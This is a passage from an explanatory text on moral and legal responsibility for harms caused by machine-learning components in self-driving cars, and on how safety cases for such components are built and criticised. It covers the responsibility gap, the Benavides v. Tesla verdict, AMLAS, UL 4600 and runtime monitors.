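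Matthias thinks machines that learn break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift system keeps adapting to the traffic in a tall building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker did not choose the settings that caused the wait, and neither did anybody in the building. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
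2. The makers of a learning system can neither control nor foresee its particular outputs.
3. Its users can't do so either.
4. So when one of those outputs does harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias does not expect society to give up machines that learn, and he thinks it is unjust to punish people for what they could not control. He treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument. This makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because a court can order a company to pay damages without finding that anyone controlled the outcome.

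He also describes programmers turning from "coders" into "creators" as their methods change. In the most extreme case, genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program, and machine-generated code comes between the programmers and their product. Braking code drafted by a language model similarly comes between engineers and their product, although they can still read it and test it against its requirements.

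### Testing the premises

The first premise is too strict if it requires people to foresee the particular outcome. Drunk drivers do not know whether they will hit anyone, or whom, but they are responsible for driving because they could foresee the risk.

Developers can often foresee a risk quite precisely. Suppose they know that a braking function missed 5% of children in tests and that the fleet will meet 2,000 children in its path in a year. If the test result holds on the road and the encounters are independent, they should expect 100 misses, though they can't predict which children the function will miss. The standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 10, so the total will very probably be between 80 and 120.

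In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost as well as they could is no guarantee against an error by one of them. That is true, but a person can be responsible without having had a guarantee. Another of his examples supports this. A program looks for lung cancer in microscope pictures, and its programmer has deliberately made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias calls this the correct decision. If it can be correct, it could also have been wrong, and the programmer can be asked to defend it. Choosing the ratio of a to b in the braking function's cost formula is the same sort of decision.

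A defender of the gap could fairly say that this makes the developers responsible for the risk, but not for the injury to a particular child. Developers who took a reasonable risk may owe the child's family an explanation and compensation without deserving blame for the injury. But older technology also leaves this gap, and Matthias accepts it there. He thinks that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

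The second premise, about the makers, is most plausible for a system that keeps learning in service. Matthias relies heavily on this kind of learning and predicts that practically useful machines will have to learn while they operate. So far, however, regulated vehicles have used frozen models, which do not learn in service. The makers of a frozen model chose the data, the threshold and the release date, and they could test the exact weights on any image they liked before release.

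How much the developers could foresee depends on the failure. If their own tests showed that the software fails to detect children at dusk, they foresaw such failures. If they never tested it with children at dusk, their ignorance is a poor excuse, because an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. The premise that they could not foresee a failure holds only when no reasonable test would have found it, for example when the cause is an odd combination of coat, light and background that nobody had reason to suspect.

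Learned components probably have more failures of this last kind than hand-written code, since nobody can read the weights and deduce where they will go wrong. But the developers know before release that some unknown weaknesses remain, and somebody has to justify letting the car drive at 50 km/h instead of 30 despite them. If the company learns what happened in a crash and leaves the same weights on the road, it can foresee the next one and can no longer use surprise as an excuse. So for a frozen model, the argument at most removes the grounds for blame the first time an undiscoverable failure does harm, provided that the decision to release was reasonable.

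The third premise is about users, whose control varies widely. A passenger in a robotaxi has almost no control, while a driver using an assistance feature can brake but may not know when to. Matthias argues that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or acts faster than they can. A manual may still require the driver to watch the road at all times, even if the driver lacks the control needed to fulfil that duty. In the earlier example of a child 1.10 metres tall, a car at 50 km/h had 0.6 seconds to recognise her and decide to brake, and a driver who waits to see whether the car will react uses up that time.

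Human responsibility would not necessarily shrink even if no individual had enough control over learned software. An organisation may have control that none of its employees has alone, because it can hire more testers, delay a release or recall a fleet.

### Too many people, or the wrong one

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty in 1996, the *problem of many hands*. People did have control, but so many shared it that outsiders can't find out who should answer for the result. Her example was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Many programmers and executives had contributed to it, which obscured the responsibility of the key individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes a similar point about complex technology in general, that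 the more people and components share a task, the harder it is to explain afterwards what went wrong.

Shared causes can even make everyone look innocent. In the earlier example of a dirty lens and poor labels, the car would have braked for the child only if both had been fixed. The fleet operator can truthfully say that cleaning the lens alone would not have saved her, and the labelling contractor can say the same about improving the labels. A court or manager who examines one party at a time will clear both, although together they could have prevented the crash.

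*Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often did not think they had the power or responsibility to address the questions in ethics guidelines. They left some of this work to people earlier or later in the supply chain. The interviews suggest that dividing software into modules weakens engineers' sense of responsibility for the whole. They can't show whether generating code or tuning parameters automatically weakens it further, because the study had no comparison group of engineers who did the same work by hand.

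*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people assigning blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computer stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall warning had stopped at extreme angles, and it started again when the nose came down, wrongly suggesting that lowering the nose was the mistake. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American headlines focused on the pilots,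 but some of the reports mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the pattern to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

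The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator deserved some blame, because she had been watching a television show instead of the road. Elish's idea helps to explain why so little blame fell on the people who had designed the braking delay and supervised her.

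Elish chose well-known accidents and drew heavily on press coverage, so her article illustrates the pattern but does not show how common it is. She says that not every complex system produces it. In the Therac-25 cases, the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, months of inquiries came before the publicity, and the manufacturer took the blame.

These diagnoses call for different remedies. If nobody could have had control, society can compensate victims or do without the machine. If control was spread among many people, better records and clearer duties should help. If an operator with too little control is blamed, the operator needs either more control or less responsibility. The last two problems can occur in the same crash. Police and reporters may blame the person at the wheel partly because the other people who shared control are so hard to find.

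### Meaningful human control and named duties

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a remedy in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people wanted a human to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a person who approves each attack may still have very little real control, because they lack time or understanding, and that people can control a system well without operating it directly. Like Matthias, they build on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control, but they set two conditions for the whole system of people and machines.

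The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the designers care more about a child than about a smooth ride, the car should behave differently when a child appears. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

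Companies can try to meet the tracing condition by naming *duty-holders*. One person would answer for the data, including who appears in the pictures and what the labellers skipped. Another would answer for training, including the penalties and thresholds. A third would decide on release, with the power to refuse it. Each needs to know the evidence for their own decision and be able to defend it, but doesn't need to understand every weight.

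A thought experiment shows what these proposals add. An engineer writes a script that uses the braking function's cost formula to tune the threshold t. In the formula, a is the penalty for each missed person and b is the penalty for each needless stop. She sets both to 1 as placeholders, expecting someone to replace them. Later, a manager schedules the script to run every night on new recordings and put the result straight into the next release. One week, most of the recordings come from roads with many shadows and few pedestrians.

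| Threshold | People missed | Needless stops | Cost if a = 1 and b = 1 | Cost if a = 10 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 40 | 44 | 80 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 102 |

The optimiser sets the threshold to 0.80, and the release manager sees only that all the tests have passed. A few days later, a car gives a child a score of 0.74 and does not brake, although under the old threshold it would have braked and saved her.

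On Matthias's argument, this looks like a responsibility gap, since nobody chose 0.80 or knew about it. But anyone who had glanced at the script's output could have foreseen the effect, because raising t can only remove braking commands and the script had already counted five more missed people.

The arrangement fails the tracking condition because the optimiser weighted hitting a person and stopping for a shadow equally, although everyone at the company would say that hitting a person is far worse. If someone had set *a* to 10, the optimiser would have kept 0.70 that night even if nobody had checked the result. Reviewing the weights in the cost formula can therefore matter more than approving every number the optimiser produces.

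It also fails the tracing condition, because the necessary understanding was split between the engineer and the release manager. The engineer understood what the script did but did not know that its output went straight into use on the road. The release manager knew that people would hold him responsible for the release but did not know that the threshold could change.

The company should have set up meaningful human control in advance, and the manager who automated the process without a review step is still responsible for not doing so. The engineer has a smaller share of the responsibility, for leaving placeholders in safety software without a warning.

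Naming a duty-holder for release would probably have helped, but only if that person had enough time and information to judge the decision and the authority to say no. Suppose the release manager has to sign for every changed parameter, receives 400 of them each evening, and is not allowed to delay the release. He will have signed for the 0.80 and will be blamed for the crash, although he had little chance to prevent it. The company's sign-off procedure will have made him a moral crumple zone.

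### How the law allocates liability

Courts and legislatures have to decide who compensates injured people, even while philosophers disagree about who is responsible. Britain names a responsible company in advance, the EU has made it easier for victims to prove a claim, and in the United States a jury often divides the responsibility after an accident.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically its manufacturer or software developer. According to the law firm SHMA, this entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a published register identifies it. If nobody aboard is in a position to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the vehicle.

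Under the Act, the *user-in-charge* is a person who could take over the vehicle but is not controlling it while its self-driving feature is engaged. With some exceptions, that person is not criminally liable for the way the vehicle drives. They must still take over if the car issues a proper request, and they keep other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. A separate Act of 2018 covers compensation. Shoosmiths, another law firm, explains that the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a vehicle driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

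This largely stops the law from blaming users for the system's failures, and it gives victims and regulators a company to deal with. Inside that company the problem of many hands remains, because the Act does not divide responsibility between the people who labelled the pictures and those who tuned the threshold. Most of the scheme is not yet in operation. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes rules for automated passenger services as the first significant parts to take effect. The government published draft safety principles for consultation in June 2026, and another law firm, CMS, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

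The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that anybody was careless, as long as the product was defective and the defect caused the damage. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for later updates under their control. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so the 1985 directive will still apply to most cars on the road for years.

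The family of a child hit by the hypothetical car would ordinarily have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which could mean explaining a million weights. The directive requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that they are likely. One example in the preamble is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. A court can also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

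A limited form of Matthias's foresight condition remains as a defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company cannot use this defence merely because it never looked for the defect. Member states may restrict the defence under certain conditions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The American case concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human driver must supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through a stop sign at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured Angulo.

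Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the rest (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, so he paid no part of the award, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

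The plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot had three design defects: it worked on roads Tesla had not designed it for, it checked the driver's attention only through the hands on the wheel, and its automatic braking ignored objects outside the lane. All three were the result of decisions people had made about parts of the system other than the software's perception of the road. The jury could assess those decisions without looking inside a neural network, much as an assessor could have found the weakness in Uber's tracker by reading its design.

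Tesla (2025) argued in a motion to overturn the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla said that no car in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted, and that tests showed none of that year's most advanced models could have avoided the crash at his speed. It also warned that such verdicts would discourage companies from introducing new safety features.

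Tesla has a point about causation. An investigator can replay a log with a different threshold, but can't find out what McGee would have done that evening if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. He might have watched more carefully, or he might still have dropped the phone and reached for it. The argument about pressing the accelerator is weaker against the claim that Autopilot encouraged him to stop watching, because that claim concerns what he did before the final seconds.

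In February 2026, the judge refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, with support from business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In September, the victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety was misrepresented to McGee and that its defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November, so the award could still be reduced or overturned (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

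### What liability leaves open

The size of a payment can depend on facts unrelated to how badly a company behaved. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most American states, a driver whom a jury found 67% responsible would collect nothing. If McGee had been the one injured, Tesla would probably have paid nothing in such a state for the same defects, although its moral responsibility for the design would have been no smaller.

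Chance also affects who is blamed. Two companies might release identical braking software after identical tests, but only the first company's car encounters a child in an unusual coat and hits the child. Only that company faces consequences, although if the decision to release was careless, both companies were equally careless. Many people nevertheless feel that the first company has more to answer for, and philosophers still disagree about whether that feeling is justified.

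Legal protection doesn't settle the moral question either. Suppose a user-in-charge in Britain sees that the car has not detected a child, has three seconds to brake, and does nothing. The Act would probably protect that person from prosecution for the way the car drove, but hardly anyone would say they had done nothing wrong.

A payment can also end a dispute before anyone has to explain what happened. Insurance Journal notes that earlier lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving capabilities had been settled or dismissed without a trial. The Benavides case went to trial, but even then the evidence was hard to obtain. According to Electrek, Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered them. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned the company for violations she called "willful". Those records may matter as much as the money to a family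 who wants to know why the car did not stop.

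## Building and attacking a safety case for a learned component

Before releasing a car, a company can set out in a safety case why it believes the car is safe enough, so that others can check its reasons before anyone is hurt. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition under which a safety case covers only a given application in a given operating environment.

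### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Suppose a test report shows that the hypothetical braking function missed 18 of 1,000 adults. The report is *evidence*. The developers use it to support a *claim*, such as "the function misses no more than 3% of adults in daylight". The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, here that the adults in the test resemble the ones the car will meet. The argument depends on *assumptions*, for example that the cars on sale will have the same camera as the test cars.

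Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the notation's main elements.

| Element | Usual shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The function misses no more than 3% of adults |
| Strategy (how a claim divides into smaller ones) | Parallelogram | Argue separately for each group of pedestrians |
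| Solution (a piece of evidence) | Circle | Test report on 1,000 adults |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Daylight, up to 50 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Cars on sale have the same camera as the test cars |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why 3% is an acceptable limit |

Arrows lead from the top goal through smaller goals until each branch ends in evidence. A small diamond marks an unfinished branch. Developers can start from an *argument pattern*, a reusable diagram with blanks for the details of their system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

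A well-organized GSN diagram can still contain a bad argument. The notation helps reviewers spot missing evidence but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method, covers a learned component from its first requirements to its use on the road. Each stage has its own argument pattern, which the developers complete with the evidence they produce.

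| Stage | What the developers do | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet | Descriptions of the vehicle, its surroundings and the component; list of allocated requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into requirements that a model can be tested against | Performance and robustness requirements; results of expert review or simulation |
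| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements with reasons; log of how the data were made; validation results |
| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model independently on data kept from its developers | Test results; reasons for trusting the test data; sometimes mathematical proofs |
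| 6. Deployment | Install the model and check it in the vehicle | Log of assumptions; check of the hardware and software; integration tests |

Paterson and colleagues work through an example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. They start with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps judged against a careful and competent driver, and how many signs the car will meet over that distance. After allowing for braking distance and the many pictures the camera takes of each sign, they require the detector to find a sign in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of pictures, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

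In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues combine all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A requirement can become weaker when it is restated this way. A detector that finds the sign in 92% of pictures and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of about 0.92, so it passes the new requirement but fails the original requirement to find the sign in 95% of pictures. Paterson and colleagues do tell developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements, which developers could not do for this detector.

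The detector must also cope with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developers need pictures of every combination that can occur. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads don't use. They also add artificial pictures of heavy rain because they have too few real ones. An assessor can question such decisions only if the developers have recorded them.

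For verification, a tester adds fog to the pictures until the detector no longer meets its requirement. In an illustrative graph, this happens at 0.5 on the tester's fog scale, so the developers must show that fog on the car's routes will stay below that level. Before deployment, they repeat the verification tests on the car's small computer, which stores the weights less precisely than the computers used for training.

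Work on the safety case continues after the system enters service. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly identified cancer but did not mark all of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard at the design stage. After users encountered it, the safety team returned to the hazard analysis on which the first stage depends.

Researchers, including AMLAS's co-developer Richard Hawkins, have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and a pedestrian emergency-braking system. But Paterson and colleagues describe their paper as mainly conceptual and are still evaluating the method. They leave open how to define precise safety metrics, justify the requirements on data, and keep the evidence valid in service. AMLAS also relies on someone else having correctly worked out what the whole vehicle must do to be safe.

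### A small case for the braking function

Suppose the developers want to use the hypothetical braking function in a self-driving car. They have retrained the network with more pictures of children, and it now misses 18 of the 1,000 adults in the test set, down from 20, and 2 of the 100 children, down from 5.

The top claim of the safety case is that the function does not add unreasonable risk to pedestrians. Its context is city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, with nobody at the wheel. Without that last condition, the claim would be almost trivial, because a function that never braked would add no risk if an attentive driver were already doing the braking.

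| Supporting claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| A. The pictures represent the pedestrians the car will meet, including half-hidden children | Number of pictures of each group; a check of 1,000 labels |
| B. The function misses no more than 3% of adults | 18 of 1,000 missed |
| C. The function misses no more than 3% of children | 2 of 100 missed |
| D. A runtime monitor slows the car when the network's output becomes unreliable | Tests with a covered lens and a frozen picture |
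| E. If A to D are true, the remaining risk is acceptable | Review by safety experts |

Every claim comes with some evidence, and both measured miss rates are below the limit, so a manager in a hurry might well approve the release.

### Where the case breaks

The test results do not support claim C. If the new version were no better than the old one and missed 5% of children, it would still miss two or fewer in a test of 100 about 12% of the time. At the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, two misses in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The test with adults is large enough to lower that limit to about 2.7%, so it supports claim B. To support claim C, the developers would need to test the function on about 850 children if it kept missing 2% of them.

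Claim A explicitly covers half-hidden children. If only six of the 100 children in the test were half hidden, and the function detected all six, its true miss rate for such children could still be as high as 39%. In addition, if the labellers skipped half-hidden children in both the training and test pictures, the function could overlook such a child without the test counting a miss. Testing on more pictures labelled in the same way would not reveal this problem.

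Claim E has an even larger gap. A fleet that meets 2,000 children in its path each year could fail to brake for 60 of them and still meet a 3% limit, which nobody would call acceptable. The developers might reply that the limit applies to single pictures and that the car takes many of each child as it approaches, but then they need evidence about whole encounters. If the company would tolerate at most one failure to brake in ten years, the function can fail in no more than 1 in 20,000 encounters. Nothing in the case connects 3% of pictures to 1 in 20,000 encounters, and a panel of experts cannot supply the missing measurement.

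The developers could replay recorded approaches and count the children the function detects too late. They could also lower the speed limit in the top claim, or keep a driver responsible for braking while they collect more evidence. Either restriction would make the product less impressive but its safety case easier to defend.

### Prompts and defeaters

UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is meant to keep developers of autonomous vehicles from overlooking whole subjects. According to its scope, it requires a safety case built from claims and provides extensive lists of prompts for what the case should address. A prompt about partly hidden pedestrians, for example, would make it harder for the braking team to justify leaving them out.

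UL 4600 is used to assess the quality of the safety argument and leaves the vehicle's design to its makers. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark, so the team could not use it to decide whether 1 in 20,000 is good enough. The scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add their own items to the prompts.

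*Assurance 2.0*, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts part of the case. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. The developers have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. "Two misses in 100 are compatible with a true rate of 6%" would be a defeater for claim C until somebody tested more children.

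Assurance 2.0 also limits an argument to five kinds of step, which Chen and colleagues list: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. A *side claim* states what must be true for a step to work. If the braking team calculated the risk per encounter by multiplying the miss rates of successive pictures, the side claim would be that the misses are independent. Writing this down lets a reviewer object that an unusual coat may cause the detector to miss the same child in every picture.

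Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer at the British company Wayve, applied the framework to Wayve's end-to-end driving system, AV2.0. They divided its life cycle into 15 activities, such as planning tests and handling incidents. For each activity, they considered the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and how to measure the quality of each. A complete case would have at least 150 parts. They created 15 worksheets to record these parts and published three.

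In one published worksheet, the claim is that suitable people test the system, and the evidence is their résumés and a report checking them against a list of required skills. In another, the claim is that the methods for monitoring the cars after release are appropriate, and the evidence is documents and audit reports. The third covers requirements and includes a scoring report on the training and test data. The published tables contain no defeaters or driving results.

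The Wayve example shows how to organise a large body of evidence about an end-to-end system. It gives hardly any reason to believe that AV2.0 brakes for children, because a network can be bad even if its tester is well qualified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and want to develop more quantitative ones.

### Runtime monitors and simpler fallbacks

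Claim D depends on a runtime monitor, like the one proposed for the battery network. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe a way to build one from a safety rule written in a formal language. One of their rules is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". The detector's confidence must therefore exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away. A program converts such rules into a small monitor. If the detector breaks a rule, the car can stop in a controlled way, switch to a simpler backup controller without AI, or slow down and leave more space.

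Yang and Wang tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. The monitor checked whether the detector's confidence was above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images with a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. The detector failed this requirement in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor flagged 29 of the 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. It used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

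These results are encouraging, but the test was small. With only 31 failures, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as about 21%. Yang and Wang calculate that its false-alarm rate could be up to 3.6% per scenario. At that rate, a car that meets 50 such scenarios a day would have nearly two needless interventions.

The two failures that the monitor missed are more worrying. In both, the detector labelled a pedestrian with high confidence as another object, such as a statue, and the monitor's rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. The simulator can check this rule because it has the true label of every object, but a car on a real street does not. The car would need a second source of information, such as a thermal camera, or a rule that triggers braking when an object labelled a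 statue starts to move.

For the braking function, this means claim D is too broad. A monitor of this kind can slow the car when a pedestrian it was tracking disappears, or when the network's confidence keeps dropping. The team's tests with a covered lens and a frozen picture don't show that the monitor can help a child the network never detected.

### A driving model that follows instructions

Some newer systems raise questions that older argument patterns do not cover. SimLingo is a *vision-language-action (VLA) model*, which takes in camera pictures and written instructions and produces driving actions and explanations in words. A passenger could tell such a car to reverse while somebody is walking behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore offers one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for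 accepting safe ones.

They began with a hazard analysis of nine driving situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. For each, they considered what could happen if SimLingo obeyed a dangerous instruction. They also listed "safe events", the expected results of obeying a reasonable instruction, which ordinary hazard analysis leaves out. This second list matters because a car that refused every instruction would never obey a dangerous one but would be useless to its passengers.

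The result is a partial safety case whose top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its stated context is the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the only sensor. Yu and colleagues designed the argument's structure but ran no new tests of how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions. They leave ambiguous and deliberately hostile instructions for later work.

The claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions also depends on how well it perceives its surroundings. "Reverse" is a safe instruction in an empty street but a dangerous one if a child is behind the car. If the model does not detect the child, it may interpret the instruction correctly and still obey it. To assess this branch of the safety case, an assessor would therefore need evidence of how often the model misses children behind the car, as well as evidence about language. A forward-facing camera could not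 capture those children.

Yu and colleagues fill in the case by searching the system's documentation for suitable evidence for each of the lowest-level claims. They say that the goals can reveal where safety work is still missing, but their procedure has no separate step to search for evidence *against* a claim. The most common criticism of safety cases is that developers find it too easy to skip this search.

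### Arguing towards the desired answer

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that one of her main objections is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A company that wants to sell a car has a reason to conclude that the car is safe.

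This bias can arise even when everyone is honest. Suppose the braking function misses 5% of children, and the team tests it on a batch of 100 pictures of children. The function has about a 26% chance of missing three or fewer and so appearing to meet the 3% limit. If the team blames each failed test on unusual pictures and tries a new batch, the function has about a 77% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the safety case includes only the passing result, it will use genuine evidence to support the false conclusion that the function meets the limit.

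The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's findings, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people preparing it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

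Defenders of safety cases can cite the same inquiry. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He therefore blamed how people had done the work and did not reject the idea of a safety case. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not fully answer Leveson. If an expensive official process can so easily become a search for reassurance, a company needs safeguards against that as well as good intentions.

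Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech that his inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would matter if it changed the task. A team told to show that the braking function is safe will look for passed tests. Asking the team to list every way the function could kill a pedestrian would make them think about half-hidden children and mislabelled data.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, also challenged the criticism. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he asked why the people who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. His question is useful because any approval process may be vulnerable to the bias. But he offered no evidence that aviation's assessors are free of it, and a person checking a design against fixed rules has less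 room for wishful thinking than a person judging an open-ended argument.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Developers can still reduce the bias by setting limits before testing, reporting every test, and paying an independent reviewer to find defeaters.

It also helps to start the safety argument early. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues write in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2026) that, in their experience, many people in the car industry still treat the argument as something to finish at the end. A team that works this way tends to build its argument around whatever evidence it already has. Loba and colleagues want developers to begin the argument alongside the first design and revise it as the system develops. If the braking team had written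 down claim C before collecting any data, it would have known early that 100 children were too few.

### How confident should a reader be?

Many people would like to express the final judgement of a safety case as a number. That number depends on how the doubts about the individual claims are related. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of five claims, and the top claim requires all five to be true. If the doubts are independent, the overall confidence is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If one bad set of labels would make all five claims false together, it could be as high as 95%. If no two claims can be false at the same time, it is 75%.

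The range of possible overall confidence is very wide in a large safety case. With 150 claims at 99% confidence each, overall confidence would be only 22% if the doubts about them were independent, but 99% if the doubts were completely shared. The assessor would also have to justify the 99% figure, which is especially hard when the evidence for a claim is a résumé.

Researchers have proposed many elaborate methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually show an example in which the answer looks plausible, without testing the method in an experiment or on past cases.

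Defenders can reply that a safety case doesn't need one overall number. Developers can put confidence limits on the claims they can measure, such as miss rates, and describe the remaining doubts in words. This is probably the best current approach, although two careful assessors may still reach different conclusions from the same case.

### Weak links in long documents

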